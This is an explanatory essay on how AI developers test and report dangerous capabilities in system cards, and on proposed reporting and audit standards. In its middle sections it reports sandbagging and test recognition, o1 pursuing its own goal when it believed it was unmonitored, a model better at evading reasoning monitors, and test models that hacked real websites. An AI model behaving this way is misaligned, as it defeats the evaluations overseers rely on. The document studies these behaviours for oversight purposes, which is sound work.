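When a model refuses to answer a test question, such as one about nerve agents, the grader marks the response wrong, and the tester can't tell whether the model knew the answer. Developers therefore run some tests on a pre-mitigation version, which lacks some or all of the safety training and other safeguards, to measure what someone could do if the safeguards failed. Post-mitigation tests use a version with the safeguards in place and measure what an ordinary user can get.

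OpenAI tested o1 both before and after mitigation. Nine experts held 42 conversations about nuclear and radiological weapons with the pre-mitigation model and rated its help as low risk in 32 cases and medium in 10. The post-mitigation model refused all the prompts that had led to a medium rating or higher. In its comparison with biology experts, OpenAI published overall results only for the pre-mitigation models, because the post-mitigation models consistently refused some kinds of question. A low score caused by these refusals would have been accurate, but most readers would have mistaken it for a lack of ability.

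Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article published by FAR.AI, argue that every developer should report both. A model may seem safe only because it knows little, in which case its safeguards may be too weak for a more capable successor. A capable model with strong safeguards may be safe behind a company's website, but dangerous if somebody steals it or finds a new jailbreak. The researchers illustrated the argument with four models:

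| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often than o1, but a reader who saw only the first column could not tell the two apart. Jailbreaking o1 would give an attacker a more knowledgeable assistant than jailbreaking Gemini 1.5 Pro would, but those two models look much alike in the second column.

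The numbers are only an illustration. Bowen and colleagues had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they used multiple-choice questions harmless enough that the models would not refuse them. Answering such questions takes much less ability than helping someone build a weapon. Their survey of developers' practices found that OpenAI reported both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1, Anthropic only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3.5, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. The survey is also out of date. Their article is dated July 2025 but describes OpenAI's card for deep research, published five months earlier, as forthcoming.

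The argument holds up better than the survey, although a model labeled "pre-mitigation" may still decline to answer. In an appendix to the o1 card, the pre-mitigation o1 avoided unsafe answers on the standard refusal test at least 96% of the time in all twelve categories, including 98% of the time on requests for help with violent crime. The pre-mitigation o1-preview did so much less reliably, with a safe rate of only 57% on sexually exploitative content. A model can avoid an unsafe answer without refusing, and the pre-mitigation o1 clearly did answer OpenAI's biology questions, where judges often preferred its answers to those of experts. Still, these figures suggest that it continued to hold back on some requests, which could have lowered its scores on other tests.

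Removing safety training can also make a model less capable in other ways, because the versions with and without it have gone through different final training. In OpenAI's virus-genome task, o1-preview succeeded in every run with safety training and in none without it. A developer that tested only the version without safety training would have recorded no successes. OpenAI tested both, but it could have made the other results easier to interpret by reporting a refusal rate with each score.

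### Models that recognise a test

Tools, extra attempts and a version without refusals help a model that is trying to succeed, but they help much less if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. A sandbagging model might underperform in all of a hundred attempts, so a pass@100 of zero would be almost no evidence about its ability. A success would still prove that the model has the ability, so readers have most reason to doubt the reassuring results, in which the model fails.

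Tests of behaviour are also less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may refuse a request, or leave a tempting target alone, when it would not do so in real use. The o1 card contained some early evidence of this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, built scenarios in which o1's goal conflicted with its developer's. In 37% of them, o1 followed the developer's goal when it believed it was under evaluation and pursued its own when it believed it had been released with little oversight. Apollo had designed the scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

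By late 2026 developers routinely reported that their models recognized tests. According to the review on thezvi, OpenAI wrote in the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found it better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Each finding makes the other more serious, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it has noticed a test.

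The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard such evidence has become to interpret. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, some of OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while the harder ones showed a small net gain. Among the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. His best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, and he sees further hints of this in its answers to SecureBio and in work for the UK AI Security Institute.

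Ordinary differences in elicitation could produce the same pattern. Sequitur may have used better prompts or tools, or asked about skills that had improved more. If the model was sandbagging, it is also unclear why it did so well in Sequitur's tests, which it might have recognised as tests too. Mowshowitz says he worries about sandbagging in general, but the published scores can't be used to tell whether his explanation or differences in elicitation produced the pattern.

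Developers can gather better evidence by training the model on examples of the task and testing it again. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already, whether it was holding back or had misunderstood the task. Developers can also compare scores on tests that the model seems to recognise as tests with scores on similar ones that it doesn't, although this will misclassify results when the model suspects a test but doesn't say so in its reasoning.

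## From test results to a verdict of safety

Even a score from a well-run test doesn't show whether a model is safe. The developer also needs an argument that connects the score to a decision, and a complete argument has five parts:

1. The harm it fears, such as a terrorist group releasing a known virus.
2. An ability the group would need from the model, such as finding mistakes in laboratory work.
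3. A test of that ability.
4. A cutoff, which is the result that would change the developer's decision.
5. The result the model obtained.

The cutoff is the part that developers most often leave out. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch examined the system cards from spring 2025, and his main complaint was that developers reported strong results without explaining why those results indicated safety. His secondary complaint was weak elicitation.

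Suppose a model fixes 35% of faulty laboratory protocols and the median expert fixes 42%. The developer clears the model for release because it scored below the median expert. The next model fixes 55%, and the developer clears it too, arguing that written questions are easier than real laboratory work. Both arguments may be sound, since failing an easy test is good evidence of inability, while passing one proves little. But readers still don't know what score would have stopped a release.

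Without a cutoff, a favourable verdict is also weaker evidence. Suppose half of the models a developer tests are dangerous, and that 90% of the harmless ones and 20% of the dangerous ones pass by scoring below a fixed cutoff. A model that passes then has an 18% chance of being dangerous. If the developer instead looks at the same scores and finds a reason to clear half of the models that would have failed, 95% of the harmless models and 60% of the dangerous ones pass, and the chance rises to 39%.

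### The biological verdicts of spring 2025

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, the threshold for its High level. For o3, it reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said one was saturated, and o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the others. A reader could easily conclude from these results that o3 had already reached the threshold.

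OpenAI may still have been right. Written tests do not measure hands-on skill, which was its reason for judging that o1 would be of limited use to people without expertise. But it did not explain what o3 still lacked or what result would have changed its mind. If beating the experts on a test did not change the verdict, it is hard to see what score on that test would. OpenAI did warn readers that o3 was close to the threshold, which suggests it was not interested only in reassuring them.

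Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. This standard is lenient, since a model that helped with most stages most of the time would pass and might still greatly help an attacker. Google mentioned open-ended testing by red teams but gave results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it outperformed one.

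Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, which it said "remained below the thresholds of concern". Unlike the other two developers, it gave thresholds for many of its biology tests, but it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

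Stein-Perlman calls two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, one for a set of questions about bioweapons and the other for an experiment on how much the model helped people. A threshold for such an experiment can easily be set too high for any model to reach. If people score 25% without the model, for example, a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%.

The security reasons for keeping biology questions secret rarely apply to the cutoff. A sentence such as "we would add safeguards if the model beat the median virologist on this test" contains nothing an attacker could use in a laboratory. An attacker might use it to choose which model to try first, but the scores in the card already make that possible.

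### Hacking scores without a danger level

OpenAI rated deep research a medium risk for hacking because it judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Deep research had solved 70% of these challenges without using the internet. OpenAI did not publicly define "sufficiently", so the same score could have supported a high rating equally well.

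OpenAI had better evidence from simulated networks, where its models could not complete realistic attacks unless testers gave them the solution code. A model can be good at puzzles and still be unable to plan a long attack. If the verdict was based on the simulated networks, OpenAI could have told readers that a high score on the puzzles no longer mattered.

Anthropic named two kinds of network test as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. On one, Claude Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the four. On the other, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 showed "generally higher performance" than 3.7 Sonnet on all three simulated networks. The older model had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, but Anthropic reported neither its score nor the score it would have found concerning.

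Google also did not say which hacking results would have changed its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The omission mattered less in this case, because Stein-Perlman thought the scores were low enough to support the verdict.

### When developers could no longer rule danger out

A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm, or that safeguards will prevent the harm even if the model is capable of it. Until May 2025 the leading developers relied on the first argument. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that someone could try to synthesise a virus like COVID and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". By the end of that summer OpenAI, Google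 DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

None of them claimed to have proved it, and they didn't need to. An unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists, while a missing one could contribute to many deaths, so a developer should require much weaker evidence to add safeguards than to leave them off. A vague cutoff therefore did little harm for Opus 4, but it mattered more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the extra protection.

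Caution about one level of danger doesn't justify a claim about the next. Anthropic wrote that it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed its next tier of safeguards, ASL-4. In September 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before any model reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, that promise included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close. The policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those tests.

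Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the tiers worked. It had disclosed the change by publishing a marked-up copy. But without the promised tests, outsiders had less information for judging whether Anthropic had really ruled out ASL-4.

The argument from safeguards also needs a cutoff. If a developer concedes that its model may be dangerous, it has to show how often attackers get past the safeguards and state what success rate it would accept. Stein-Perlman compared what the four companies had published by late summer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasonable outlines of the classifiers that screen conversations, and decent evidence that these were hard to beat. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI mentioned "filters" without describing them. It reported that even without filters its model answered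 at most 1% of harmful requests, yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman allows that xAI may have deliberately kept its safeguards narrow.

Filters are useless against someone who steals the model and runs it elsewhere, and the companies' claims about preventing theft were weaker. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but did not say which kinds of attacker it could stop. xAI claimed to be secure against any attacker short of a government, which Stein-Perlman found very implausible. Anthropic said it could keep out organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Since a hacker can often take over an employee's account, the exclusion may cover many outsiders too.

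A safeguard also has to be switched on. If a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests in testing but covers only 90% of a company's traffic, about 11% of dangerous requests will get through instead of 1%. An attacker who finds the uncovered part will face no filter. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not previously noticed. Attack tests run on a working classifier would not have revealed the gap. According to a post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

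### Asking the staff

For biological weapons, developers could respond to uncertainty by adding safeguards. Responding is harder when AI speeds up AI research, because the developer wants this ability and is usually its heaviest user. The worry is that models will improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Developers used to address this worry with tests of research engineering, but those tests became too easy for the models.

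Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 already showed the problem. A critic whom wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the model had nearly saturated all of the company's tests of AI research. According to the same card, the median heavy user on the staff thought the model had doubled their output. The mean estimate was more than triple, so a few people must have given very high figures.

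Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of these tests by the time of its February 2026 card, and Anthropic based its verdict mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Outside tests were also inconclusive. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to Understanding AI, its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

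Asking the staff is sensible because they use the model every day on the work in question and see failures that a benchmark misses. But 16 people is a small sample. If 17% of similar staff would have said yes, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 16 would. The respondents also work for a company that wants to release the model, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) reviewed the longer version of this argument, in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes account of changes Anthropic planned to make, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It also argues that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.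 A survey about replacing researchers can't rule that out, because all sixteen respondents could be right that the model can't replace a junior colleague even if it makes each of them twice as fast.

By the time METR published the review in May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the February report did not cover. Anthropic had apparently claimed that Mythos made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defends surveys as one of the best available ways to measure such effects, especially for unreleased models. But it objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran its survey, even though the result was nearly the only direct public evidence of Mythos's effect on productivity.

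### Thresholds that move

Anthropic had by then changed its safety framework to rely less on fixed commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, recounts that the 2026 version dropped a promise not to go ahead with a model if doing so would be dangerous. The company argued that, given the competition, keeping the promise blindly would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The company also found that years of published thresholds had not produced agreement about how dangerous its models were, especially in biology.

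Fixed thresholds become outdated. A score that looked alarming in 2023 may be ordinary two years later, and a developer that must honour an obsolete threshold will either delay a harmless model or look for a way around the rule. The developer can replace the threshold with a better one, and if it announces the change, with reasons, before it tests the next model, readers can still check the verdict against the new threshold. They have more reason to be suspicious if the developer changes it while a release is waiting.

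In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic reworded its thresholds again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi has no substantive objection to the new wording on AI research, but worries that the threshold for novel biological weapons is now too narrow because it covers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways a model might help. thezvi also predicts that developers will bend a threshold when a seemingly harmless model has crossed it, and will act on an obvious danger even when no threshold requires it. If that is right, readers learn more from a developer's record than from its rules, though a new company has little record to examine.

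The verdicts have become hard to check. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the executive summary at first rated the alignment risk "low", while the chapter it summarized rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Because the card gave no measurable threshold between the two ratings, a reader who noticed the mismatch could not have used the test results to tell which rating was wrong.

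Two months later the rating rose to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its hacking tests. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It was right to change its assessment, and an incident like this is better evidence than many planned tests. The best argument for leaving room for judgement is that no fixed cutoff would have accounted for such an incident.

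### METR's review of the August report

The August report also covered AI research. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Twice as fast was the company's threshold, which the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

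On 5 November METR published two documents that bear on this claim. One reviewed the AI-research section of the August report. METR had read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

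The other was METR's own estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

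The August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Anthropic finished training two stronger internal models after that date, so the October estimate does not by itself show that the report was wrong. The criticism of the report depends instead on METR's comparison with the private material. Outsiders can't tell from the word "understates" how large the gap was.

METR had far more access than any reader of a system card. Between 12 August and 29 October it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and documents on research AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

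In return, Anthropic could redact anything it liked. METR submitted about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still tell readers how much access it had been given and which findings relied on the redacted material.

The main public evidence that remains is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

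The choice of models also affects the figure. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included Anthropic's newer, unreleased models. A system card usually describes one released model, so a series of cards may not show acceleration that is visible inside the company.

The index can also miss an important ability. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased system, Model 2, that was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. For concerns about automated research, the substitution test deserves more weight than the index.

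Staff estimates were much higher than either figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

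The two kinds of figure could both be true. If a share f of a project's time is staff work and AI makes that work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of a project's time goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run, making the staff work twelve times as fast makes the whole project only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the staff work took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast. A card that reported only the staff estimate would therefore suggest a much larger change than one that reported only the overall pace.

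It remains debatable whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October. Because the threshold is numerical, the argument has narrowed to what the number should measure. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of between 1.7 and 1.8, which falls short of a doubling. If the threshold counts the total pace, however, Anthropic had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read both the findings and the company's policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

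Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR described.

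That is a stronger case for secrecy than the one for hiding a biology cutoff, because a rival would want a working method for speeding up AI research. But it is less convincing as a reason for the public August report to leave a milder impression than the private evidence, because Anthropic could have given a higher estimate or a wider range without revealing any of the causes.

A faulty argument also doesn't mean that the verdict is false. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, when METR reviewed the misalignment section of the same August report in October, it questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold. He wrote that the company planned to publish, in the coming weeks, its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where it stood against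 its safety framework.

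## Proposed standards for reporting evaluations

Many of the reporting faults described in earlier sections could be fixed by adding a sentence or two that gives the number of prompts, the version tested or the score that would have changed the verdict. Since 2025, researchers have drawn up several lists of what to report, along with proposals for checking it. All are voluntary, though regulators can borrow from them. The EU's Code of Practice (covered in the next section) already calls for its signatories to run state-of-the-art tests.

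### STREAM

The most detailed list covers chemical and biological tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria apply to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not to red-teaming or experiments on how much a model helps people.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to write down |
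|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability the test concerns, what a given score would show, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how the graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and attempts |
| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, its margin of error, and results under other conditions |
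| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was no such group |
| Interpretation | 5 | The verdict, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Anyone can grade a card with the published rubric, but no official body judges compliance. A criterion earns half a point if the developer gives a stated minimum of information, a full point if the developer also gives most of the further details, and no points otherwise.

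To earn half a point under the criterion on thresholds, the developer must say whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For a full point, it must also give the score ranges, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. In the sample answer, an imaginary developer has registered with an outside body that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model that can't match the undergraduates almost certainly lacks the skill. A higher score would be weak evidence of danger and would lead to more tests. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would not use. The verdicts of spring 2025 lacked a cutoff like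 the 60% in this answer.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a card can meet their standard while reporting badly flawed tests, and they say that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Under the criterion on versions, a developer that tested something other than the released model must estimate the difference in capability, but a brief description in words is enough. OpenAI's statement in the corrected o1 card that the later changes were "incremental" would probably have qualified, even though those changes may have made the model better at hacking.

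McCaslin and colleagues also anticipated several objections. A developer can keep hazardous details secret without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's confirmation. To discourage empty compliance, the criteria require specific facts, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than a general description. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, found that many criteria need only a few sentences, and supplied a three-page template. However, the developer has to put everything in the card, even facts already published in the benchmark's paper, so a card with a dozen biology tests would need a dozen completed templates.

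Adding up the points would create another misleading aggregate, because a card could earn 22 out of 23 while omitting how the developer drew out the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues therefore treat a card as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

### Three cards measured against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) was the first published comparison of system cards against the STREAM reporting standard. It graded the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none came close to meeting the standard. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The cards were older than the standard, so the results show how far ordinary practice was from a later ideal. Two people graded most tests separately, though only one graded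 Gemini's at first. The whole group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for its long questions about biological threats. Anthropic at least partly met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. If each criterion is judged by the best example in any card, the developers together at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met eight. They could therefore close much of the gap by copying one another. For the same virology test, for example, only Google reported margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores.

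None of the cards met the other seven criteria. Among other things, they lacked sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the verdict. Developers may have withheld questions for fear of helping attackers, but Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen and still show how hard a question is. Anthropic described its private set of 33 bioweapons questions only in general terms, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

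The virology test also shows how much an unexplained choice of format can affect results. OpenAI asked for the single correct option, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier format probably no longer distinguished the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers about the format.

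Reed and colleagues also added expert scores to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, which makes Google's reassuring conclusion look much less obvious. The researchers disclose that one comparison is unfair to the experts, who took the virology test in its harder format.

### Who did the testing

STREAM includes little about the testers themselves. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report cover six matters: who the testers were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They also propose that testers justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and say which model changes would make the results outdated. All of this could go into an existing system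 card.

The researchers scored each of these points from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) in 20 reports that developers and outside testers published from 2023 to 2025. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had examined (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how testers were selected and paid (0.15). Only three reports covered selection, payment or conflicts of interest at all, and those mostly discussed people recruited for human baselines. None stated when its results would expire. OpenAI's o1 card scored 0.89. Scores were inconsistent even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

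How much a reader should trust a result depends partly on how long the testers had and whether the developer had to approve their report. A low score is weaker evidence if the testers had a week than if they had two months. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who design, run or study evaluations. They learned that readers mostly judge testers by reputation, and that some report writers leave out how they chose evaluators because they lack time or think the technical details are enough. Outside testers depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. Several interviewees wanted standard timetables because commercial deadlines reduce the time for testing.

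The interviews also support the objection that longer reports will have fewer readers. Policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level, so the main users are other testers. Six more headings would help testers but do little for legislators. Filling them in would also take time that small testing organisations could spend on testing, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. Readers still could not verify what the testers wrote.

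### A database with two kinds of reader

*Evaluation Cards* addresses the problem of length with software that gathers results from leaderboards, testing tools and volunteers into one database, so developers don't have to fill in another form. Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain summary.

Each score is classified by up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. For example, these levels show that GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The software can break down an overall score only if the developer has published the breakdown. If OpenAI's refusal results for o1 were in such a database, a reader could open the overall failure rate of 8.0% and find the 13.4% rate for non-violent illicit requests.

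The software also attaches four signals to the results: whether an outsider has the settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports used comparable setups. Researchers see a list of missing settings, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The comparability signal is meant to flag mismatched test settings, like those in OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o.

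The database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. When a developer and an outsider both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported results. Of the 181 groups of scores that came from several organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the software's 5% threshold.

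That last figure probably overstates the disagreement, because the threshold ignores random variation. A setting may also count as missing only because nobody copied it from a system card into the sources the software reads. Leaderboards rarely include the private dangerous-capability evaluations that matter most for judging safety, so the database is more useful for checking a developer's marketing than its risk assessment.

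### Outside audits

A reader can use these standards to see what a developer failed to disclose, but not whether its disclosures are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose that independent auditors examine the companies from inside. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion:

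| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Problems it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | More of the models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, and practices that depart from stated policy |
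| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and relevant records | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers in the near term. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels infeasible or nearly so. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

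AAL-2 would help readers of system cards the most. Its auditors would rerun some of the developer's own tests, check statistically that the model they examined was the one on sale, and read the records behind the release decision. They could find an unfavourable result the developer had left out if it was in an area they sampled and the developer was not actively hiding it.

Brundage and colleagues want to audit whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in classifier coverage is an example. METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 had some features of AAL-2, such as internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only the pace of AI research, and the public saw a heavily redacted version. Under the proposal, the public would also get a redacted report, but the company's board, and in some cases regulators,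 would see the full version. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The cost of audits would be modest for the largest developers, but harder for a small one to bear. Time is a bigger problem, because an audit lasting several months might end after a newer model had replaced the one under review. The proposal therefore combines slow reviews of the organisation with shorter ones triggered by each release. To discourage auditors from being lenient with the companies that pay them, it would require them to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from a developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay their fees. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could still become a formality, and suggest a separate body to oversee the auditors. Several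 of the contributors work for organisations that could win business from such a scheme, so their cost estimates need close examination, though these contributors also know the work better than most people.

There are still few auditors to hire. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is partly meant to help new auditors start, with guidance on running existing automated tests.

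### Writing the plan before the results

Preregistration makes selective reporting harder because developers file their evaluation plans before they know the results. Auditors look for selective reporting after it has happened. Regulators in most countries require preregistration for clinical trials, where companies had often hidden evidence that a drug was ineffective or had side effects.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues adapt preregistration to AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators write down their goals, test design and work plan, and register them before running the tests. They may depart from the plan but must explain every departure. Carro and colleagues observe that recent system cards say very little about why developers chose the tests they reported, or whether they ran others. They also warn that a form completed after the tests can make questionable practice look respectable.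 The same criticism applies to any checklist that a developer fills in after seeing the scores.

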